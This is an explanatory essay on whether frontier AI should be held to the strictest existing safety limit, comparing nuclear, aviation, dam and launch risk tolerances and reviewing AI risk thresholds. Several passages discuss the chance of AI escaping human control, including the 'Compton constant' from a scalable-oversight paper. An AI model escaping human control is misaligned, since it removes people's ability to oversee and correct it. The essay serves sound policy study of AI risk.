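# Adopting the strictest existing safety limit as the risk tolerance for AI

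## How regulators state tolerable risk, and how far their limits differ

A risk tolerance is the level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead. Governments set such levels for nuclear reactors, aircraft, chemical plants, dams and rocket launches. Most hazards have their own regulator, and the rules, limits and practice by which it governs that hazard are called a regime. The regimes developed separately, and their limits differ enough that one regulator forbids a chance of disaster that another accepts.

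Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, has almost no numerical limits on tolerable risk yet. One proposal is to hold AI developers to the strictest limit already in use elsewhere. The usual candidate for this anchor, or starting point for a new limit, is a nuclear safety goal for large releases of radioactivity. Differences between regimes can be reduced by tightening the laxer ones to match the strictest (levelling up) or by loosening the stricter ones (levelling down). People who agree that the regimes conflict still disagree about which to do, and some would leave the differences alone.

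### Individual and societal risk

Regulators measure danger to life in two ways. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular exposed person, such as someone who lives beside a chemical plant. Societal risk is the yearly probability that a single event kills many people. Accidents that kill ten people and accidents that kill ten thousand need separate frequencies, so regulators express societal risk as a line on an F-N chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

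A hazard can pose a low societal risk but a high individual risk, or the reverse. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Brian Ehrhart and three colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes an oil pipeline that avoids every city but passes close to one small community. The societal risk is low because few people live near the pipeline, but those few may face an unacceptable individual risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the opposite example, a car model whose technical faults kill with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000. An owner might accept that risk, since Dutch traffic as a whole kills about four people in 100,000 each year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the faults would kill about one person a century. With 10 million, they would kill about 100 people a year,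 although the risk to each owner would be the same.

Limits also differ in the slope of their F-N lines, which determines how much rarer a deadlier accident must be. Under a limit of the form F = k/N, where k is a constant, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Engineers usually call this risk-neutral. Under F = k/N², it must be a hundred times rarer. British rules for dangerous cargo and Hong Kong's rules for hazardous plants use the first form, while the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland use the second.

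### Goals, limits and estimates

Nuclear regulators use both legal limits, which the law forbids exceeding, and safety goals, which they aim to meet. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly frequency, per reactor, of accidents that severely damage the reactor core. Large release frequency is the equivalent estimate for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity outside the plant, though countries define "large" differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ as an objective. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, Finland and France impose a legal limit of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times stricter.

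Under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), or ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable, the usual term for radiation doses), an operator must keep reducing risk even below the limit, until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many regimes therefore set an upper figure, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a lower figure, below which operators need not reduce it further, and apply ALARP between them.

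Nobody can observe a frequency of once in a million years. Engineers estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment, which models the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. For a hazardous cargo that might explode in transit, the chain looks like this:

P(accident) × P(release | accident) × P(ignition | release)

The upright bar means "given that". The first term can come from operating records, the second from models of impact and the third from experiments. With invented values of 10⁻², 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, the product is 10⁻⁵. Analysts can calculate this even if no such explosion has ever happened. The method's weakness is that they may fail to think of a chain. The estimate is then too low, and a regulator who compares it with a limit may accept more risk than anyone intended.

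### Why every limit has a unit

A probability means little without stating what it covers and over what period. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. Nuclear regulators count reactor-years because reactors stand in one place for decades. Aviation regulators count flight-hours because an aircraft's exposure grows with its time in the air. For a rocket, the natural unit is the launch.

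How strict a limit is depends just as much on the range of accidents it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American launch rules used to cap the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a single cap of 100 in a million (10⁻⁴) for all three combined. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total permitted risk stayed about the same.

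Stating risk per unit of distance can also mislead. Dutch rules state the societal risk of dangerous cargo per kilometre of route. The Federal Railroad Administration survey advised against copying them for American railways, because a long route could pass and a short one fail even if both threatened the same number of lives.

### The limits side by side

The table lists some of the best-known figures. Those for core damage and large release come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum compilation that cites the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, as their source.

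| Regime | What the figure covers | Figure | Unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, United States | Core damage / large release | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵ | Reactor-year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Nuclear, Japan | Core damage / large release | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵ | Reactor-year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Nuclear, Canada | Core damage / large release | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶ | Reactor-year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
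| Nuclear, Finland | Core damage / large release | 10⁻⁵ / 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Reactor-year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Nuclear, France and Russia | Core damage / large release | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁷ | Reactor-year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Nuclear, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ | Plant-year | Koessler and colleagues |
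| Aircraft, United States | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | Flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| Rocket launch, United States | Risk to the public as a whole / to the most endangered person | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁶ | Launch | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Shipping, international | Death of a given person ashore | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴, negligible below 10⁻⁶ | Year | Federal Railroad Administration |
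| Dams, US Bureau of Reclamation | Failures, by number of deaths | A sloping line, with expected deaths per year constant along it | Year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |

Dams have no single figure because their regulators mostly use charts. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, contrasts the F-N charts that most of them use with the Bureau of Reclamation's f-N charts. An F-N chart plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, while an f-N chart plots the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N.

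Accounts of the American large-release figure differ because the NRC uses two figures, for different quantities. Its 1986 policy statement on safety goals proposed a guideline of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for any large release, and the agency applies that figure as a goal to new reactor designs. For plants already running, it uses 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and counts only large early releases, which happen before people nearby have had time to leave. Anyone who applies "the American nuclear figure" to AI has to say which of the two they mean.

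Most rows of the table do not share a unit, so comparing their exponents does not show that aviation has the strictest limit. The nuclear rows do share a unit, and their limits differ tenfold for core damage and a hundredfold for large release, although the countries are not all measuring the same size of release.

Limits on individual risk can also be compared fairly, since nearly all regulators state them per person per year. Koessler and colleagues find that many regulators have settled on 10⁻⁶, perhaps because they copied one another, but other limits differ widely. Among the single-figure limits in the Federal Railroad Administration survey, the Australian state of Queensland allows new industrial facilities to impose a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the site boundary, while some American rules on cancer risk work out at 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about a one-in-a-million lifetime risk spread over seventy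 years. The Queensland limit is about 3,600 times the American one.

### Accidents that kill a thousand people

Societal limits spread further still. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration survey yield these upper limits:

- 10⁻⁴ a year for communities near British roads, railways and ports that carry dangerous goods (F = 0.1/N)
- 10⁻⁶ for hazardous plants in Hong Kong, and for liquefied natural gas plants under the main American standard (F = 10⁻³/N)
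- 10⁻⁸ for Belgian installations (F = 10⁻²/N²)
- 10⁻⁹ for Dutch and Swiss installations (F = 10⁻³/N²)

The limits on that list differ by a factor of up to 100,000. The lower lines, below which a risk counts as negligible, range from 10⁻⁷ in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ in Switzerland. Koessler and colleagues, who cite the survey in their argument about AI, give the range of acceptable risk as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ and attribute the 10⁻⁶ level to Britain. However, the original formula for the British line is 10⁻⁴/N, which gives 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 deaths.

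Some of the gap arises because the limits apply to different units. The British limit covers a whole community beside a transport route or port, while the Swiss limit covers a single installation or 100 metres of road tunnel. A ten-kilometre tunnel has a hundred such stretches, so the Swiss rule would allow up to 10⁻⁷ a year along its full length, which reduces the gap with Britain from a factor of 100,000 to 1,000. The gap also depends on the size of the accident, because the two limit lines have different slopes. At ten deaths the British limit is 10⁻² a year and the Swiss limit is 10⁻⁵, a factor of 1,000 before any adjustment for units.

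Hong Kong and Belgium prohibit any accident that would kill more than 1,000 people, rather than limiting how often one may happen. Read literally, that is a limit of zero, and it is hard to see how a plant could prove that it complies. "The strictest existing limit" is therefore less definite than it sounds, because which limit is strictest depends on the unit and the death toll, and for the largest accidents the strictest rules give no frequency that a regulator could adopt.

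### Two disparities that people confuse

Besides the probability of harm they allow, regimes differ in their implied cost per life saved, which is the cost of a rule divided by the number of deaths analysts expect it to prevent. Economists compare that cost with the value of a statistical life, the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. In a paper on ship stability, Spouge (2015) separates cost-benefit criteria from risk criteria proper because cost-benefit criteria evaluate the need for a safety measure and do not directly evaluate the significance of the risk.

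The same limit on individual risk can lead to very different costs per life saved. In an invented example, a regulator requires two identical plants to cut the individual risk to their neighbours from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ a year, using equipment that costs each plant $36 million and lasts 40 years. The first plant has 10,000 neighbours, so the equipment prevents 0.09 expected deaths a year, or 3.6 over its life, at $10 million each. The second has 100 neighbours, so the equipment prevents 0.036 expected deaths over its life, at $1 billion each, a hundred times as much.

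Regulators who follow the same spending policy can also end up with very different levels of risk. Suppose two regulators both require every measure that saves a life for less than $10 million. That policy may reduce the risk to 10⁻⁷ where safety is cheap, but only to 10⁻⁴ where it is expensive. Comparing only the probabilities would make the two regulators look inconsistent by a factor of a thousand. Published comparisons of real rules show wide gaps in cost per life saved. A proposal to hold AI to the strictest limit starts from differences in probability, while the complaint that society overspends on nuclear safety is usually about differences in cost per life saved.

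### How AI developers state their tolerance

AI has almost no counterpart to the figures in the table above. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, and is a reasonable first filter. A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be, and is the only one of the three that is a risk tolerance in the sense used in nuclear safety. They advise companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly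 on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for that decision.

The companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first setting a limit on risk. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Its "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to a regulator's wording. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not quantify "severe". Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had described the right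 level as unclear in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

AI companies in general also define tolerable risk mostly in words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Typical policies use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition to them. The criteria follow a framework that one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, so the totals measure how closely each policy matches one particular view of what it should contain. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on the scoring, since readers can see for themselves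 that these thresholds contain no probability. Outside AI, purely verbal thresholds, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is "low", appear to be very uncommon in regulation, according to Koessler and colleagues.

Reviews from 2026 suggest that little has changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, described the thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". It added that a capability test shows whether a model can do something dangerous, but not how likely or severe the harm would be.

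Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They say their parameter values are illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any figure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers to address catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues report that the statutes define this as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition includes a frequency, so the statutes set a severity, the horizontal axis of an F-N chart, but leave each company to decide what frequency it will accept.

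## The case for holding AI to the strictest limit

To fill in the frequency that California and New York left blank, a regulator could borrow the strictest limit from another industry. The argument for doing so has seven steps:

1. Hazards that threaten the public with comparable harm deserve comparable protection.
2. Regimes protect the public to very different degrees.
3. The lax limits are mostly mistakes. Late regulation, industry pressure or ignorance explains them better than any considered judgement that people should bear more risk.
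4. The strictest limit is therefore the best evidence of what a society demands once it attends to a hazard.
5. Advanced AI threatens harm at least as severe as the hazards under the strictest limit.
6. A limit written for one of those hazards keeps its meaning when regulators apply it to AI.
7. So AI should meet at least that limit.

Writers on AI risk have published some of these steps, usually one or two at a time. The rest are a reconstruction of what their conclusion requires.

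Behrens and Özcan state the opening principle in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. After comparing four industries, they conclude that AI "should be treated like other high risk technologies". They also give the best published support for the claim about late regulation. Several industries, they write, got their risk thresholds "surprisingly late", often only after an accident had hurt members of the public. The United States had no safety guidelines for federal dams until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan use this history to explain why AI is still largely unregulated, but they do not claim that today's dam limits are too loose.

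The argument about industry pressure also appears in print, but only about AI. According to Fortune (2023), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a festival audience that sandwiches were regulated more tightly than AI and that technology companies had spent decades persuading governments that regulation stifles innovation. He made no claim about dams or railways. The appeal to ignorance and the inference from "the lax limits are mistakes" to "the strictest limit shows what society wants" are both reconstructions. Advocates also rarely argue that a limit for one hazard should apply to another. They assume it should when they compare a nuclear figure with an AI one.

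### Adopting the figure or treating it as a ceiling

The conclusion comes in two versions. On the strong version, the highest risk that society should tolerate from AI equals the strictest existing safety limit, so regulators adopt that figure. On the weaker version, that figure is a ceiling, and the right limit is probably lower because AI's worst case is worse than a reactor's.

The weaker claim may well produce the stricter rule, so the names can mislead. It is weaker in that it commits its defender to less. They have to show that the nuclear limit is sound for reactors, that AI could do more damage than a reactor, and that AI's benefits do not justify a bigger risk, but they don't have to show that dam or railway limits are mistakes. However, the weaker claim lacks the strong version's main attraction, a definite number, since "below 10⁻⁷" could mean 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰.

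### What the nearest advocates claim

Russell comes closest to making the whole argument. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". That limit, 10⁻⁸ a year, is ten times stricter than the strictest large-release figures in the table above, the French and Russian 10⁻⁷.

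He explained his reasoning in an interview for a press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He said that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This is the weaker version of the argument, which starts from the nuclear figure and lowers it because extinction is more severe.

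Russell's starting figure and the reduction applied to it are both open to question. One in ten million matches the French and Russian figures for large releases, but "meltdown" suggests core damage, for which the countries in the table use 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Applying the same reduction to 10⁻⁵ would give between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. The reduction, a factor of ten to a hundred, is also surprisingly small. If a large release would kill 8,000 people, extinction would kill about a million times as many, so a risk-neutral limit would be 10⁻¹³.

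Russell adds that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his own limits, that implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The same article quotes much higher numbers from company heads, 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, but those are not yearly figures, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. More generally, Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would amount to an F-N line for AI, with extinction at its far end.

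A second advocate is a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, who wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak for themselves and not for MIRI. The engineer estimates that the highest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts is very roughly a one-in-10,000 chance per year of one death, about the risk an average American accepts by driving. NASA accepts a one-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. Operators who might poison a nearby city work to far tighter standards, and they do not start if they cannot show the required level of safety.

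The engineer compares these figures with a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The engineer concedes that the survey figure covers the whole field over all time, while a refinery's figure covers one risk for one year, and that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. The engineer still thinks the gap is too large for those corrections to close. A ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and heavy investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. Together, these would lower the survey figure to between one in 20,000 and one in 1,000. The engineer doubts that anyone can meet a standard of three in a million.

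The forum compilation that supplied the nuclear figures in the table above ends with another ceiling version of the argument, which its author labels ideological and optional. The author argues that people who gamble with everyone's lives and get no second chance should tolerate much less risk than skyscraper engineers do. The author names no limit for AI and thinks abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates.

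In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues use precedent more cautiously. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and cite the American aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight-hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Until regulators act, they say, companies should state their own tolerance and must justify "any significant deviations" from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

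This makes existing limits the default. A company may depart from them if it can justify doing so, whereas the strong version would allow no exceptions. Campos and colleagues also give an example of what a tolerance might look like, a cap of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They mean only to illustrate the format, but a nuclear regulator would find the number startlingly high.

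Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the AI industry is abandoning thresholds society settled long ago. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In their account, American engineers devised the first formal risk analyses for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and still held that technology to demanding limits. AI companies now cite a race with China as a reason to loosen safety requirements for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think this will backfire because unreliable models will introduce new weaknesses into the weapons and infrastructure that depend on them.

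They support this argument only in part. They want AI systems to meet established thresholds, but they regard extinction scenarios as speculative and insist that nobody can assess safety outside a particular use. They would find a single figure for "AI" as strange as a standard for vehicles in general. Aviation authorities have no such standard and instead certify a given aircraft design for given conditions. Their examples also show that "the established threshold" can refer to many things. One is a grading scheme for protective equipment, whose top grade allows the equipment to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Another is a proposal by Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, for an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a far lower design target. They print the target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 10⁻⁷. In either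 case, Starr's upper bound is at least a thousand times his target.

Many people who want caution don't adopt an existing numerical limit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) urge developers to build in margins of safety and to err on the side of safety when evidence is limited. They decline to give definitive likelihoods and ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that many parties have deliberated over.

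### How low the ceiling goes

If the limit should be lower for more severe harms, it is hard to say how low it should go. The physicist Adrian Kent worked through this problem two decades ago, in a dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One group of physicists calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, and called this safe.

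Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify going ahead. He stressed that the figure was an upper bound and that the true risk might well be zero.

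He then asked what limit would be consistent with existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it fell below 10⁻⁶ a year. Kent took a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people and scaled the figure in proportion:

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

He thought the acceptable risk should be far below this, because people are averse to very large losses. Counting future generations lowers the limit further. If ten billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit would fall below 10⁻²² a year.

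Kent's paper is the closest published precedent for the argument about AI. Kent starts from a strict existing rule and argues from consistency to a limit for a worse hazard. The same reasoning is a problem for anyone who would set AI's limit at 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸. If AI's worst case is extinction, and severity is the reason to be stricter, then scaling the limit in proportion to severity gives something like 10⁻¹⁵, which would make Russell's figure ten million times too loose.

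Kent anticipated several objections. One is that a limit that ignores benefits will be too cautious. He partly agreed, since research might, with some small probability, save a great many lives. Others had told him that such limits were Utopian and would halt much of human activity, and he replied that nobody had yet tried hard to meet them. Some people would also accept a new risk if it were smaller than those nature already imposes. Kent cites an estimate of 10⁻⁸ a year for the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, which might well kill everyone. Russell's looser figure for extinction is the same size, so it is borderline by this test, while a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would require the risk from AI to be ten million times smaller than the asteroid risk.

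### The Compton limit

Advocates who want a precedent for extinction rather than for a reactor accident usually cite the physicist Arthur Compton. During the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer told Compton that Manhattan Project scientists were worried an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, and burn up the planet. Compton reportedly decided that the work should go ahead only if the chance of this was less than three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the first test took place in July 1945.

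The number is poorly documented. It comes from a 1959 article the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

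No known calculation yields the figure either. In LA-602, a report kept secret until 1973, the Los Alamos physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that a burning atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced it. Kent notes that they give no probability estimate and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, rejected the idea of a threshold, saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been slightly less definite before a Senate committee, calling it "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

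When Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck, though being accused of gambling with the planet would have given him every reason to. Compton may well have told Buck in 1959 that three in a million was about as much risk as he could accept, but there is little reason to think that any decision in 1945 depended on that number.

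The figure has been distorted in retelling. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, about nine times stricter than the original. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times looser than the original and about ninety times the Scientific American figure.

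Even the correct version is not especially strict. With eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 expected deaths from a single test. Compton was also weighing that risk against the prospect that Germany would get the bomb first. The MIRI engineer uses the number to embarrass the AI industry, arguing that 5% is about four orders of magnitude worse than what one physicist would accept in wartime. This works as rhetoric, and 5% is worse whichever version of the number is right. But the number is a much weaker basis for a rule than a nuclear safety goal, which a regulator adopted in public and engineers have applied for decades.

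Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has named a measure of AI risk after Compton without adopting Compton's limit. The paper on scalable oversight, which he wrote with three of his students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants companies to calculate the constant too, and hopes a shared estimate would create the "political will" for international safety rules. The estimate would come before any decision about how much risk to accept.

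According to the paper, the chance of keeping control of AI shrinks with each occasion on which control could fail. With a failure probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of never losing control is (1 − p)ⁿ. At Compton's limit of three in a million per occasion, a thousand occasions a year would bring the yearly risk to about 0.3%. Compton could state his limit per event because he had only one test to worry about.

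### A common floor for competing developers

Another argument concerns competition. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). In 2023, after his open letter calling for a six-month pause had failed to produce one, Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted to stop, but "no company can pause alone".

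Suppose two developers could each spend six months making a model safer. If only one does so, it loses customers and staff to the other. Each therefore skips the work, even if both would prefer that they both did it. A limit that binds them equally removes this disadvantage, because the rival has to wait as well and neither can gain an edge by taking more risk than the limit allows.

This is a good argument for a common limit, but less clearly one for the strictest limit, since a common limit of 10⁻⁴ would also stop developers from undercutting each other beyond that point. It does add something to the case for strictness, because competitors will tend to gather at whatever level of risk the rule permits, and a lax limit lets the race continue until they reach it. An existing figure also has a practical advantage over a new one. When negotiators have no precedent, every company can lobby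 for a number that suits its current model, whereas a precedent puts the burden on whoever wants to depart from it, much as Campos and colleagues propose.

The floor has to cover every serious competitor, including those abroad, or the companies it binds will complain that it gives the lead to those it doesn't. Khlaaf and Myers West's history partly answers this complaint, since the United States kept nuclear limits during the Cold War. But an AI company that falls behind may lose its business, whereas a reactor that competes badly with a Soviet one still generates electricity. Developers could also cheat more easily than nuclear operators, by choosing optimistic assumptions about how often their safeguards will fail to lower their risk estimates. Because so little data exists to contradict these assumptions, a common limit on risk would need common rules for calculating it, and somebody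 other than the developer to check the result.

### Where the argument is most exposed

Some of the seven steps can withstand a fair amount of criticism. Regimes differ even after adjusting for units, as the hundredfold spread among nuclear large-release figures shows. The principle of comparable protection is hard to reject outright, though "comparable" has to cover more than the number of deaths. NASA's one-in-270 limit is far looser than a refinery's, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it.

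The severity premise holds if it concerns the worst case. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the outcomes that researchers have proposed for a loss of control over AI range up to human extinction, but would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Researchers have described how lost control would lead to catastrophe only in general terms. The argument can withstand much of this doubt because it only requires AI to be capable of as much harm as a large release of radioactivity, which is far less than extinction. The same report also notes that AI could cause a catastrophe through malicious use without anyone losing control of it. The doubt does more to weaken Russell's extra reduction for extinction, which depends on treating extinction as a credible outcome.

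One of the argument's two main premises is that the lax limits are errors. The late arrival of regulation is poor evidence for this, because it shows only that there was once no limit. The dam example may even be evidence against it. Congress acted just after a run of dam failures, when the public was paying close attention, so by the argument's own logic the standards that followed should reflect what society demands. Behrens and Özcan also found that government agencies commonly set acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. If the agencies behind the lax limits did that competently, the limits are judgements, and there is no special reason to think the strictest one shows what society wants. Public attention can also produce alarm, and a strict limit set out of alarm would be the mistaken one. A defender of the argument could reply that regulators should lean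 towards strictness anyway, because the two errors are not equally harmful, but that is a different argument from the historical one. Agreement among many regulators on a figure is also weak evidence if they copied it from one another.

The weaker version avoids part of this problem, since it requires only that the strict limit be right for its own hazard. Both versions also depend on the premise that the figure can be transferred to AI. A nuclear goal of 10⁻⁷ applies to one reactor for one year. If regulators gave each AI model the same allowance, a hundred models in use would together be allowed a risk of about 10⁻⁵ a year. If they gave the allowance to the whole industry, the total would stay at 10⁻⁷, and each model would get a hundredth of it. Regulators could describe either rule as applying the strictest nuclear limit to AI, but the two differ by a factor of a hundred, and whether a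 developer could prove that it complies with either is a separate question.

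## The objection that the strictest limit is as arbitrary as the others

Advocates of levelling up attribute lax limits to regulators who arrived late or gave in to an industry. Critics can reply that the strict limits may be accidents of history too. If a nuclear safety goal began as a round number that one committee suggested and others repeated, it is no better evidence of what a society demands than a dam standard is, and holding AI to it would be just as arbitrary. The American nuclear goals are a good test of this objection because the NRC has published a detailed account of where they came from.

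### One in a million, before anyone could calculate it

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress asked for "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to define it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, no method existed for calculating the overall risk from an American power reactor until a study of October 1975. Until then, regulators had assumed pessimistic accident scenarios and required several layers of protection against them.

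Numerical limits came before the method. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed limiting how often accidents could happen according to how much radioactive iodine they would release. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They called an accident serious if it exposed people to more radiation than the rules for choosing reactor sites allowed. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed the same limit, but for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

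The figure stayed the same while the accident it covered became much worse. By the late 1970s specialists generally agreed that a dose above the siting limit was not necessarily a serious consequence, so they had good reason to change the definition. But a frequency worked out for the milder accident should have changed too.

More proposals followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The table shows the main frequencies proposed before the NRC settled its policy in 1986, and the one that policy included.

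| Year | Proposed by | Event | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Atomic Energy Commission staff | Radiation dose above the siting limits | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1976 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Harm comparable to an airliner crash | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1980 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Large-scale melting of fuel | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1981 | Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group | Serious damage to the core | 10⁻⁴ |
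| 1986 | NRC | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ |

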